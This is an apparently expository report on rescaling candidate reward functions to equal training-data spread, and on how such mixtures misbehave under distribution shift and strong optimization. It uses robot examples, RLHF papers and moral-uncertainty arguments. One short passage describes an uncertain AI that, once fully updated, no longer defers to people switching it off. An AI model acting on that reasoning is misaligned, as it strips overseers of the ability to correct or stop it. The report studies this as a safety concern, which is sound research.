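# Normalizing candidate reward functions on training data, and what happens when the situation changes

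## Candidate reward functions and why their units are arbitrary

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the *agent* learns to act by collecting a numerical score. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to every state the agent can reach. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a cleaning robot stands and how the room around it looks. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects by following a policy, usually with later rewards counted a little less than earlier ones. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average return.

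Textbooks tend to supply the agent's reward function, but in practice somebody has to write it down or infer it from evidence, and both are hard. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, point out that a person's behavior usually fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, so demonstrations identify the goal only to someone who already knows how people turn goals into actions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that when people teach an agent directly, they can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching captures some features of a task better than others. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem in ethics, where philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, so an agent that should act ethically may have to divide its confidence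 among several.

In each case the designer has a list of *candidate reward functions*, R₁, R₂, ..., any of which might be the intended one. Each candidate R_i gets a *credence* w_i, the probability that it is the right one, and the credences sum to 1. An agent can maximize the credence-weighted sum, Σ w_i R_i, with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the rewards being added may have no common unit.

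### What a change of units does

Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for any positive number α and any constant c, the reward functions R and αR + c have exactly the same optimal policies in every environment. It therefore makes no difference to the agent's optimal behavior whether its reward is in "dollars or cents", as they put it.

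The proof uses the fact that a policy is optimal when, in every state, the expected value of following it is at least as high as that of any single departure from it. Multiplying the reward by a positive α multiplies the difference between these values by α, so its sign stays the same. Adding c to the reward of every state raises both values by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. Amin and Singh's example is a world of four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 without changing how any agent would behave.

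The result about the constant depends on the kind of task. Amin and Singh worked with tasks that never end and in which later rewards count for less. If the agent can end the task early, a constant bonus at every step rewards it for continuing, so the best policy may change. This problem doesn't arise when a reward function scores a finished product, such as a written answer, only once, because every option then receives the constant once.

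Amin and Singh also proved the converse: two reward functions that lead to the same optimal policies in *every* environment can differ only by a scaling and a shift. Within a single environment, they can differ in more ways, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) formally describes the changes that preserve that environment's optimal policies. Two candidates can therefore imply identical behavior in the observed environment but different behavior elsewhere. Observing behavior in other environments can in principle distinguish such candidates, but no amount of observation can reveal the unit, because changing the unit doesn't change the behavior.

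Arbitrary units become a problem when an agent has two candidate reward functions instead of one. Suppose a cleaning robot must choose between moving the furniture to clean under it and cleaning around it. Candidate R₁ scores the dirt removed, and candidate R₂ scores how content the owner is with the state of the room. The robot gives each a credence of 0.5.

| Plan | R₁ | R₂ | 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂ | 0.5 (10 R₁) + 0.5 R₂ |
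|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the furniture | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean around it | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 |

With the original numbers, the robot cleans around the furniture. If we multiply R₁ by 10, the robot moves the furniture, even though it has learned nothing about what its owner wants. By Amin and Singh's theorem, this rescaling doesn't change which behavior is best under R₁ alone. But it has the same effect on the robot's choice as a change of credence. In the original units, the two candidates now have weights in the ratio 10 to 1, as if the robot had become about 91% sure of R₁.

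Adding a constant to R₁ matters less than rescaling it. Adding 100 raises both plans' weighted sums by 50, so the gap between them stays at 1. Where every plan collects the constant equally often, it changes how much R₁ contributes to the total but not which plan comes out ahead, so only the scale has to be chosen.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same failure with one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes, so it dominates the sum for no moral reason. They accept the sum when the candidates already share a scale, as two rival estimates of the same cost in dollars would. But they doubt whether a shared scale exists for theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules.

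One could pick a convention for the units. Amin and Singh, for their own purposes, rescale every reward function so that its worst state scores 0 and its best scores 1. This is a good way to check whether two reward functions differ only in their units, but it is no reason to think that the distance from worst to best matters equally under both. The rest of this report considers a different convention, which rescales every candidate to have the same standard deviation on the training data. The *mixture* is the credence-weighted sum of the rescaled candidates.

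### When uncertainty amounts to a single reward function

The 0.5 in the robot's sum can be read as a probability (there is an even chance that R₁ is what the owner meant) or as a weight (the owner cares about R₁ and R₂ equally). Stuart Armstrong (2020) argued in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that the two readings lead to the same behavior as long as the agent will learn nothing more that helps it tell the candidates apart. Maximizing expected reward with even probabilities on R₁ and R₂ is then the same as maximizing one known reward function, R₃ = 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂.

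Every policy has the same expected return under an uncertain reward as under the fixed average reward R̄(s) = Σ w_i R_i(s), so the best policy for one is the best for the other. Schwarzer and colleagues give a proof, adapted from an earlier result, that covers any probability distribution over reward functions provided returns are bounded. A policy's expected return under uncertainty is an average over both the candidates and the paths the agent might take, and the proof takes the average over candidates first. Because returns are sums of rewards, this replaces each state's reward with its average, R̄(s).

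That averaging discards a good deal of information. Armstrong lists several sets of beliefs that produce identical behavior, including an even split between 1.5 R₁ − 0.5 R₂ and 1.5 R₂ − 0.5 R₁. Each of those candidates penalizes what the other mostly rewards. Their average is still 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂, so an agent with these beliefs acts just like one that is evenly split between R₁ and R₂.

Uncertainty about its goal does not by itself make an agent careful, contrary to a common intuition. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen (2023) argues that however uncertain the agent is, if it does not believe that future observations will change its beliefs, it acts on the credence-weighted mixture as if that were its known goal. On this view, the property people are looking for is expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects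 its beliefs to move. The LessWrong entry *updated deference* describes a consequence for plans that rely on an uncertain AI letting people switch it off. Such an AI might serve its own goals better by first learning what it can from watching people, and once it has "fully updated" it has no further reason to defer.

The equivalence fails when the agent can still learn. Suppose the robot can ask the owner, before starting, which candidate is right. If the answer is R₁, it moves the furniture and earns 2; if the answer is R₂, it cleans around the furniture and earns 3. That averages 2.5, better than the 2 it can expect from its best plan without asking. Under the averaged reward R₃, however, moving the furniture is worth 1 and cleaning around it is worth 2. A robot that asks first does each half the time, so it scores 1.5, less than the 2 it would score without asking. R₃ undervalues asking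 because it is fixed and leaves out the fact that the robot moves the furniture only when the owner wants that.

The swap of averages in the proof assumed that the agent's path through the world is independent of which candidate is right. An informative answer makes the two dependent.

Some research builds on this possibility. In an assistance game, the framework behind *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant and a user share a reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the framework to assistants based on language models. Their program estimates how much better it would do after hearing an answer, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the question on the user. On a benchmark of household planning, it satisfied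 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model the researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, the program often estimated no benefit from asking first. Merker and colleagues direct questions at the features that the human's earlier teaching covered badly. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

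The choice of units still matters when the robot can learn. In the original units, getting an answer without a penalty for asking raises the robot's expected reward by 0.5. After R₁ is multiplied by 10, the robot expects 10 without asking and 11.5 with the answer, a gain of 1.5. If asking subtracts 1 from the reward, the question is now worth asking, again without any change in the robot's beliefs. Learning also tends to stop. Once the credences stop changing, the remaining uncertainty acts as a fixed reward function that depends on the chosen units. Ecoffet and Lehman hold credences fixed from the start, and this report does the same from here on unless stated otherwise.

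### Leaving the training data

A scale measured on data is reliable only for situations that the data cover. The *training distribution*, written D, is the probability distribution of states or outputs on which designers fitted the candidates and measured their scale. Schwarzer and colleagues treat the choice of which states to label with rewards as a design decision, and advise covering the states that the agent will visit when it later optimizes. Their proof that the method finds the best possible policy assumes this coverage and unlimited data.

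*Distribution shift* is a change in which states occur. A new environment can cause it, as when a robot trained in sparsely furnished flats goes to work in a cluttered house. The optimizer can also cause it without a new environment. A robot that searches many plans for the highest score may stack all the chairs on the table, a state that was physically possible in the training flats but that nobody saw there. This second kind of shift grows with *optimization strength*, which is how hard the search selects for a high score. One simple measure of optimization strength is the number of options the agent compares before keeping the best.

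A *proxy* is a measure that someone optimizes in place of the true objective. The weighted sum of candidates is a proxy even if every credence in it is honest, because the intended reward function is at most one of the candidates and the agent maximizes the sum instead. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once it is strongly optimized. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark about monetary policy in 1975 that gave rise to the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, and that attempts to state the law mathematically are recent.

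*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. One involves an intervention that changes the causal link between proxy and goal, and another involves other agents with goals of their own. The other two need only selection, which the paper models as keeping only the states whose proxy score is above some threshold. In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting high scores favors high noise as well as real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This form is unavoidable with any inexact proxy, but it is fairly manageable because a statistician can estimate the noise and discount for it.

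The *extremal* form matters most for rescaled rewards. In this form, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. First, the world may work differently in the new region. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Second, the relation may be the same everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that was good enough for the data. Their example is a curve fitted with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small across the observed range, after which selection moves to where those terms are large. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate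 because the behavior changes sharply as the system is scaled up.

All the later calculations use a small artificial setting that captures the case of the neglected term. Each state has two numerical features, x and y. On the training distribution they are independent and both have mean 0, but x has a standard deviation of 1 and y has a standard deviation of 0.01. For the robot, x might be the amount of dirt removed and y the distance it shifts the furniture, each measured from its training average. In that case, y hardly varied because the training flats had so little in them to shift. In new states, which may come from a cluttered house or the robot's own search, y can reach 1 or more.

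## How normalizing on training data sets the scale

Normalizing takes each candidate's unit from data. A designer draws a sample of states from the training distribution D and scores every state with every candidate. For candidate R_i, the average score is μ_i. The *spread* σ_i is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from μ_i. The designer then subtracts and divides:

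Z_i(s) = (R_i(s) − μ_i) / σ_i

The *normalized candidate* Z_i has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the sample. Its value for a state, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations the state's reward lies above or below the training average. Finally, the designer multiplies each Z_i by its credence and adds the results to get the mixture, M = Σ w_i Z_i. The values of μ_i and σ_i then stay fixed, and the agent maximizes M in every state it meets, whether or not that state was in the sample.

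Suppose the cleaning robot's sample contains only four states. R₁ counts the grams of dirt removed, R₂ is the owner's rating of the room from 0 to 1, and each has a credence of 0.5.

| State | R₁ | R₂ | Z₁ | Z₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.2 |

R₁ has a mean of 20 and a spread of 5, and R₂ has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1. A sum of the raw scores would rank the states by dirt alone, because the ratings are too small to affect the order, but the mixture puts state 2 first. Weighing the dirt in kilograms wouldn't change the mixture's ranking. If we replace R_i with αR_i + c, for any positive α, the mean becomes αμ_i + c and the spread becomes ασ_i, so Z_i stays the same and the arbitrary choice of units doesn't affect the result.

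In exchange, the result depends on the sample. Multiplying out the mixture gives M = Σ (w_i/σ_i) R_i minus a constant, so each raw reward has a weight of w_i/σ_i. In the example this is 0.1 R₁ + 5 R₂ − 5, which makes one point of rating worth 50 grams of dirt. If the sample had contained only states 2 and 3, the spread of R₁ would have been 1 instead of 5, and a point of rating would have been worth only 10 grams. The robot would then prefer state 4 to state 2, even though its credences and the two candidates are unchanged.

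### Candidates that barely vary in training

The division fails if a candidate gives every training state the same score, because σ_i is then 0. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which concerns training language models on tasks without checkable answers, avoids this by adding 0.000001 to the standard deviation. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) instead sets all the normalized rewards to zero. Both recompute the standard deviation for each batch of outputs, so either fix gives every output a normalized reward of zero when the scores in a batch are identical. The results differ if a designer freezes the scale and the candidate's scores later start to vary. Adding 0.000001 then multiplies every difference by a million, while setting the candidate to zero permanently removes it from the mixture.

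A spread that is tiny but not zero is easier to overlook than a zero spread, because dividing by it doesn't fail. In the artificial setting with features x and y, the candidate R = y has a training spread of 0.01, so Z = 100y. Adding 0.000001 to the spread only lowers the multiplier to about 99.99. On the training data, 100y varies as much as x does. In a new state where y is 1, Z is 100, and x would have to lie 100 standard deviations from its mean to match that. If the small variation in y was only measurement error, the division has also enlarged that error to the size of the real differences in x.

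Rare events make the spread hard to estimate. Suppose a candidate scores −1 when the robot breaks something and 0 otherwise, and breakages occur in one training state out of 10,000. The true spread is about 0.01, so a breakage should lower the normalized reward by about 100 units. But a random sample of 1,000 states has about a 90% chance of containing no breakage, which gives a measured spread of 0. A sample with exactly one breakage gives a spread of about 0.032 and a penalty of about 32 units.

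### How researchers set the scale of learned rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is an early example of normalizing several learned rewards before averaging them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behavior, to match these choices.

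The researchers usually trained three of these networks, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. A group of reward models for the same task is called an *ensemble*. They normalized each network independently and averaged the results, which amounts to the mixture M with a credence of one third for each network. They gave the predicted reward a standard deviation of 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. The smaller number let them keep the training settings that suited the games' real rewards. They don't say which behavior they used to measure the mean and standard deviation.

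Christiano and colleagues call normalization a typical preprocessing step, and add that it suits their method because comparisons leave the position of the rewards undetermined. Their method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. Only the difference between the totals appears in the formula. Adding 5 to both totals changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can show where zero lies.

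Reward models for language have even more freedom, because people compare answers to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can therefore add a different constant for every prompt and fit the data equally well. This makes it meaningless to take the lowest or median score from several models, since each may have its zero in a different place. The paper's solution is an extra training term that pulls the two scores in each compared pair toward a sum of zero.

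A weighted sum is less vulnerable to per-prompt constants, because each constant raises or lowers all answers to a prompt equally. The constants can still distort the scale if the designer measures σ_i over many prompts. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and its constants have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts. If the two vary independently, the pooled standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. After its scores are divided by this number, the model has less than a third as much influence on the choice between answers as an otherwise identical model without the constants.

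The scale of a preference-trained reward is less arbitrary than its zero. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1 means that people prefer the higher-reward option 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Doubling every reward changes these predictions, so the right scale is the one that matches how consistently people choose. (If people were perfectly consistent, larger rewards would always fit better, and the scale would depend on when training stopped or how strongly it penalized large values.) Two such models share a unit, the log-odds that a person prefers one option to another, until normalizing discards it. But even before then, the unit measures agreement more than importance. People may agree almost unanimously that a spelling mistake is bad and split evenly over something that matters far more.

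In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to summarize articles. They normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs that the starting model, called the *reference policy*, wrote for prompts from the task. They wanted the scale to stay consistent during training, when they sometimes retrained the reward model many times. The scale mattered because they subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the reference policy. If the reward doubles and the penalty stays the same, the penalty restrains the model half as much.

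Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe setting only the reward's zero point, by shifting it so that the dataset's reference summaries averaged 0. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, averaged the raw outputs of five reward models. The models learned from the same data with the same settings and differed only in their random seeds, which determined the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. Models this similar probably have similar units, so they need rescaling less than candidates that measure different things.

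Two papers from 2026 show that the choice of sample still varies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* comes close to the procedure described above. It runs the initial language model on all the training prompts, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, and uses them to normalize rewards during training. It does this to compare separate training runs, not to add the rewards together.

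Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, add three rewards together. One comes from a model trained on about 5 million human votes between images, another checks that an image contains what the prompt asked for, and the third penalizes unwanted additions. They normalize each reward on the current batch and give all three a weight of 1, so that none dominates because of its scale. (Their introduction mentions a common scale from 0 to 1 instead.) Because they measure the spread on each new batch, the scale changes with the image generator's output.

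### The case for equal say

These engineering choices mostly aim at stable training. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give a philosophical argument for equal spread in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to maximize the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. Their *principle of equal say* holds that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over the person's decisions.

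One of their examples compares average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, with total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. The two theories give the same score to a world with one person, so one could choose units that make their scores match there. But real decisions concern a world of billions, where a small rise in the average corresponds to an enormous rise in the total. Total utilitarianism then determines almost every choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely to be true. If the units are instead chosen to make the scores match for a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost all of these choices.

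The paper rejects the older proposal to give every theory the same range from worst option to best. In its counterexample, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and not lying is the entire range. Saving a family of four is worth only about four lives out of utilitarianism's range of twenty billion. If the two ranges are made equal, Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

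Normalizing by variance does better in such cases because variance depends on all the options, not just the two extremes. If half of all options are forbidden, the absolutist theory's standard deviation is half its range, so a lie costs 2 standard deviations. Suppose utilitarianism's standard deviation is 10 lives, because its extreme outcomes are very rare. Saving four people is then worth 0.4 standard deviations. After weighting by credence, the gain from lying is 0.396 and the loss is 0.02, so lying is the better option. If the standard deviation is 1,000 lives, the gain is only 0.004, so lying is the worse option. Whether equalizing variance gives the intuitive answer therefore depends on how common high-stakes options are.

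Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. In one, they treat a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on any choice, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so the argument supports giving theories equal standard deviations. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equal ranges. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

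Their other argument is based on the study of voting power. Suppose a person's credence in a theory rises slightly. The chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the values the theory assigns them, and so is the benefit of the reversal by the theory's own standard. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance. So if all theories have equal variance, a slight rise in credence has the same expected benefit for each. The proof assumes that the other theories don't favor any option in advance. Reward functions fitted to the same data meet this assumption poorly, because they largely assign high reward to the same states.

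One objection is that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't, and that a theory may imply that most decisions are unimportant. The authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories compare. But they think it is useful when there is no fact about the comparison, or when a theory with tiny credence and huge stakes would otherwise determine every decision. The cleaning robot may be in a better position than a moral philosopher, because if its owner can state how many grams of dirt a point of contentment is worth, that is a better exchange rate than any ratio of standard deviations.

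### A fixed prior, and the sample that replaces it

Equalizing variance requires a set of options to measure it over. *Narrow* methods use only the options in the current decision and rescale the theories each time. *Broad* methods use one scale for all decisions. The paper favors broad methods, partly because it proves that narrow ones can recommend choices that form a cycle.

The proof uses three options and three theories. One theory, with credence 0.4, ranks C above B above A. The other two have credence 0.3 each, and one ranks A above C above B while the other ranks B above A above C. When only two options are available, a narrow method gives every theory the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. A broad method avoids this. If each theory scores its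 options 2, 1 and 0 on a single scale, the weighted sums are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C ranks first, B second and A third, whichever two are compared.

The authors give more weight to another reason, which is that a theory should be able to treat some decisions as more important than others. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, who regards lying as a violation of duty. A narrow method would scale up the utilitarian's small difference to match the Kantian's large one. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow method in this sense, because it normalizes each reward separately within the group of answers to a single prompt.

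A broad method also needs a probability for each option, since common options affect the variance more than rare ones. If these probabilities came from the person's current beliefs about which options will arise, the exchange rate between theories would change as the person learned and acted. Someone might then choose an option knowing that the choice would alter the scale and make another option look better. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore propose using the person's *fundamental prior*, a probability distribution over options that does not change with later evidence. They admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls in this distribution, but reply that they are defining the correct choice, not offering a practical method for finding it.

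Training data give engineers a practical way to normalize candidate reward functions. Normalizing on a fixed training sample resembles a broad method because the scale is the same for every decision, so the recommendations can't form a cycle, and because a state can matter much more under one candidate than under another. But it replaces the prior over everything the agent might face with a sample of past cases. A sample from sparsely furnished flats contains no cluttered houses, whereas a designer's prior could give them some probability before anyone had tested a robot in one.

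Giving even a small probability to unusual states can change the scale considerably. Suppose the candidate is again R = y, and the designer's prior gives 99% probability to states like those in training, where y has a standard deviation of 0.01. The other 1% goes to states where y still has mean 0 but a standard deviation of 1. The overall variance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0101, so the standard deviation is about 0.1. Normalizing on this prior multiplies y by about 10, instead of the 100 that comes from normalizing on training data alone. If the unusual states have a probability of 10%, the multiplier falls to about 3.

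This sensitivity is also a problem for the prior, since the designer may have no good way to choose between 1% and 10%. Normalizing on the training sample avoids that guess by giving unseen states a probability of zero. The equal-say argument supports the resulting scale only to the extent that the sample resembles the options the agent will face. If the sample contained only one-person worlds, average and total utilitarianism would give the same score in every case, and so have the same mean and spread, and the sample would contain no sign that they disagree about larger populations.

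## How agreement in training permits large differences in new states

Average and total utilitarianism agree on one-person worlds because population size never varies there. Candidate reward functions can likewise agree on training data if the feature that separates them hardly varies. When that feature starts to vary, the mixture of candidates can go wrong, either because normalization created an imbalance that the raw rewards didn't have or because it left in place one that they already had. A better scale can fix only an imbalance that normalization created.

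The artificial two-feature setting is enough to show both. As before, x and y are independent in training, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and y can reach 1 or more in new states.

### An imbalance that normalization creates

Suppose candidate A is x, with a credence of 0.95, and candidate B is y, with a credence of 0.05. For the cleaning robot, A might be the likely hypothesis that the owner wants dirt removed, and B the outside chance that the owner wants the furniture rearranged. A already has a spread of 1, so normalizing leaves it as x. Dividing B by its spread of 0.01 turns it into 100y. The mixture is

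M = 0.95x + 0.05 × 100y = 0.95x + 5y

so one unit of y outweighs five units of x. Without normalization, the sum would be 0.95x + 0.05y, and a unit of y would be worth about a twentieth of a unit of x.

On the training data, the term 5y has a standard deviation of only 0.05, against 0.95 for the term 0.95x, and M has a correlation of 0.9986 with x. A robot that ranked the training states by M would therefore put them in almost the same order as if it used A alone. If y has a standard deviation of 1 in new states while x is distributed as before, the term 5y has a standard deviation of 5, and M's correlation with x falls to 0.19. B then accounts for about 97% of the variance in M, although its credence is only 5%.

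This changes what the robot does. A plan that removes three standard deviations more dirt than average and leaves the furniture alone scores 2.85. A plan that removes an average amount of dirt and shifts the furniture by one unit scores 5. The robot picks the second plan, even though it is 95% sure that only dirt matters.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an online essay about agents that are uncertain of their goals, explains that a weight fixes the ratio at which the optimizer can trade one candidate against another, but doesn't reserve a share of the outcome for each. In a normalized mixture, that ratio depends on the training spread as well as the credence. The *spread ratio*, a candidate's standard deviation after the shift divided by its standard deviation in training, measures how much its influence has changed. A's spread ratio is 1 and B's is 100. Multiplying each credence by its spread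 ratio gives 0.95 for A and 5 for B, so B has as much influence in the new states as it would have had in training with a credence of 84%.

Whether dividing by 0.01 was a mistake depends on what B's raw numbers meant. If A and B were both estimates in dollars, a unit of y was worth one dollar under B, and normalizing inflated it to a hundred. If B's unit was arbitrary, the raw sum is no more justified than the normalized one, because its coefficient of 0.05 is as arbitrary as 5. The standard deviation of a candidate ky, with k positive, is k times the standard deviation of y. Dividing by it removes k, which is what the designer wants when k is only a choice of units. But it also divides by the standard deviation of y in the training flats, which depends on how much furniture those flats had.

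### An imbalance that was there already

If we replace B with candidate C = x + 10y, C's training variance is 1 + 100 × 0.0001 = 1.01. Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.005, and its correlation with A is about 0.995. Normalizing divides C by 1.005, which barely changes it. But in a state where x is 0 and y is 1, A is 0 and normalized C is about 10, a gap of about ten training standard deviations.

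With a credence of 0.5 for each candidate, the mixture is approximately x + 5y, and the plain average of the raw rewards is exactly x + 5y. A designer who skipped normalization would therefore have the same problem, and so would one who knew that A and C were in the same meaningful unit. The candidates really do put different weights on y, and an agent that maximizes expected reward is right to take that difference seriously, but it lacks good evidence about which candidate is correct.

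Suppose each training label equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each label then gives little evidence for choosing between A and C. They differ by 10y, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training data, and one label moves the log-odds toward the right candidate by half the square of that on average, or 0.005. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 therefore takes about 600 labels, or about 60,000 if the rival candidate were x + y instead. A single label from a state where y is 1 would be enough to tell A from C, because it would move the log-odds by 50 on average.

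If y never varies in training, no number of labels can distinguish between candidates of the form x + ky, because they all give identical scores on the training data, whether k is 0, −10 or a million. They all get the same scale, and their relative credences stay the same as in the designer's prior. The mixture's coefficient on y is therefore the average of k under the prior. The same thing happens in Lavaland, a simulated world discussed later, whose training maps contain no lava.

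A few extreme candidates can largely determine that average, depending on the prior over k. Suppose the designer draws 1,000 values of k from a prior and gives each resulting candidate equal credence. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, large positive and negative values are rare and mostly cancel, and the average of k is typically about 0.03 in size. A *heavy-tailed* prior gives extreme values much more probability. The tails of the Cauchy distribution, for example, fall off so slowly that the average of 1,000 draws is as widely scattered as a single draw. If 999 of the coefficients average 0 and the last one is 10,000, the mixture gives y a coefficient of 10 because of a single candidate with a credence of 0.1%.

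*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* includes an argument that this picture is too pessimistic. Plausible candidates should overlap a good deal with the true reward function, since each received its weight for agreeing with human intuitions or predicting human behavior. An outcome that is excellent for most of them is then less likely to be terrible for the true one. But the overlap between A and C consists of the shared term x, which gives no protection in states where the reward depends mostly on y. The essay's own position is that a mixture of roughly right functions is itself only roughly right. It may withstand more optimization than its components, but it would still fail eventually.

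Candidates also don't have to extrapolate in a straight line. Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied neural networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, on eight datasets. They found that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift toward a constant, usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a reward model that learns from numerical labels by minimizing squared error, that guess is the average training reward, so its normalized score would drift toward 0. Such a candidate has a spread ratio below 1 and loses influence in new states. If all the candidates flattened out together, their relative influence would stay the same, but if one flattens while another keeps climbing, the climbing one decides the outcome, whatever its credence. How far real reward models diverge has to be measured, as the next section discusses.

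### The spread ratio for linear rewards

The same calculation works for any number of features, provided each candidate is a weighted sum of them. Write the features of a state as a vector φ(s) and the candidate's coefficients as a vector θ, so that R(s) = θᵀφ(s). The covariance matrix Σ_D lists how much each feature varies in training and how each pair varies together, and Σ_T does the same for the new states. The variance of the reward in training is θᵀΣ_Dθ, which gives

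(spread ratio)² = θᵀΣ_Tθ / θᵀΣ_Dθ

In the two-feature setting, Σ_D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.0001. If y has a standard deviation of 1 after the shift, both diagonal entries of Σ_T are 1. The table shows the formula's results for a range of candidates, including A, B and C.

| Candidate | Training spread | Spread after the shift | Spread ratio | Correlation with x in training | Correlation with x after the shift |
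|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x + y | 1.00005 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.99995 | 0.71 |
| x + 10y (C) | 1.005 | 10.05 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| x + 100y | 1.41 | 100 | 71 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| y (B) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

B and C are two points on one scale, the size of the coefficient on y. As that coefficient grows, the candidate agrees less with A in training and its spread ratio rises toward 100. For x + 100y, each feature contributes half of the training variance, so normalizing shrinks the candidate noticeably, but its spread ratio is still 71.

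A designer who doesn't know which candidates will turn up can compute the worst case, the largest spread ratio that any θ could have. To do this, the designer rescales the feature space so that the training data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the new data vary most. This is equivalent to solving Σ_Tv = λΣ_Dv. The solutions λ are the *generalized eigenvalues* of the two matrices, and the largest is the maximum squared spread ratio. Here it is 10,000, which B attains. If some combination of features never varies in training but varies afterward, the ratio has no maximum.

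Looking at features one at a time can miss a dangerous combination of them. Suppose the robot's candidates depend on the dirt it collects and on the minutes its vacuum runs. Both have a standard deviation of 1 in suitable units, and their correlation in training is 0.9998, because running longer always picked up more dirt. In a new house that is already clean, the two become independent. Each feature still has a standard deviation of 1, but the spread of a candidate that rewards the difference between them rises from 0.02 to 1.41. The largest generalized eigenvalue is 5,000, so the worst spread ratio is its square root, about 71.

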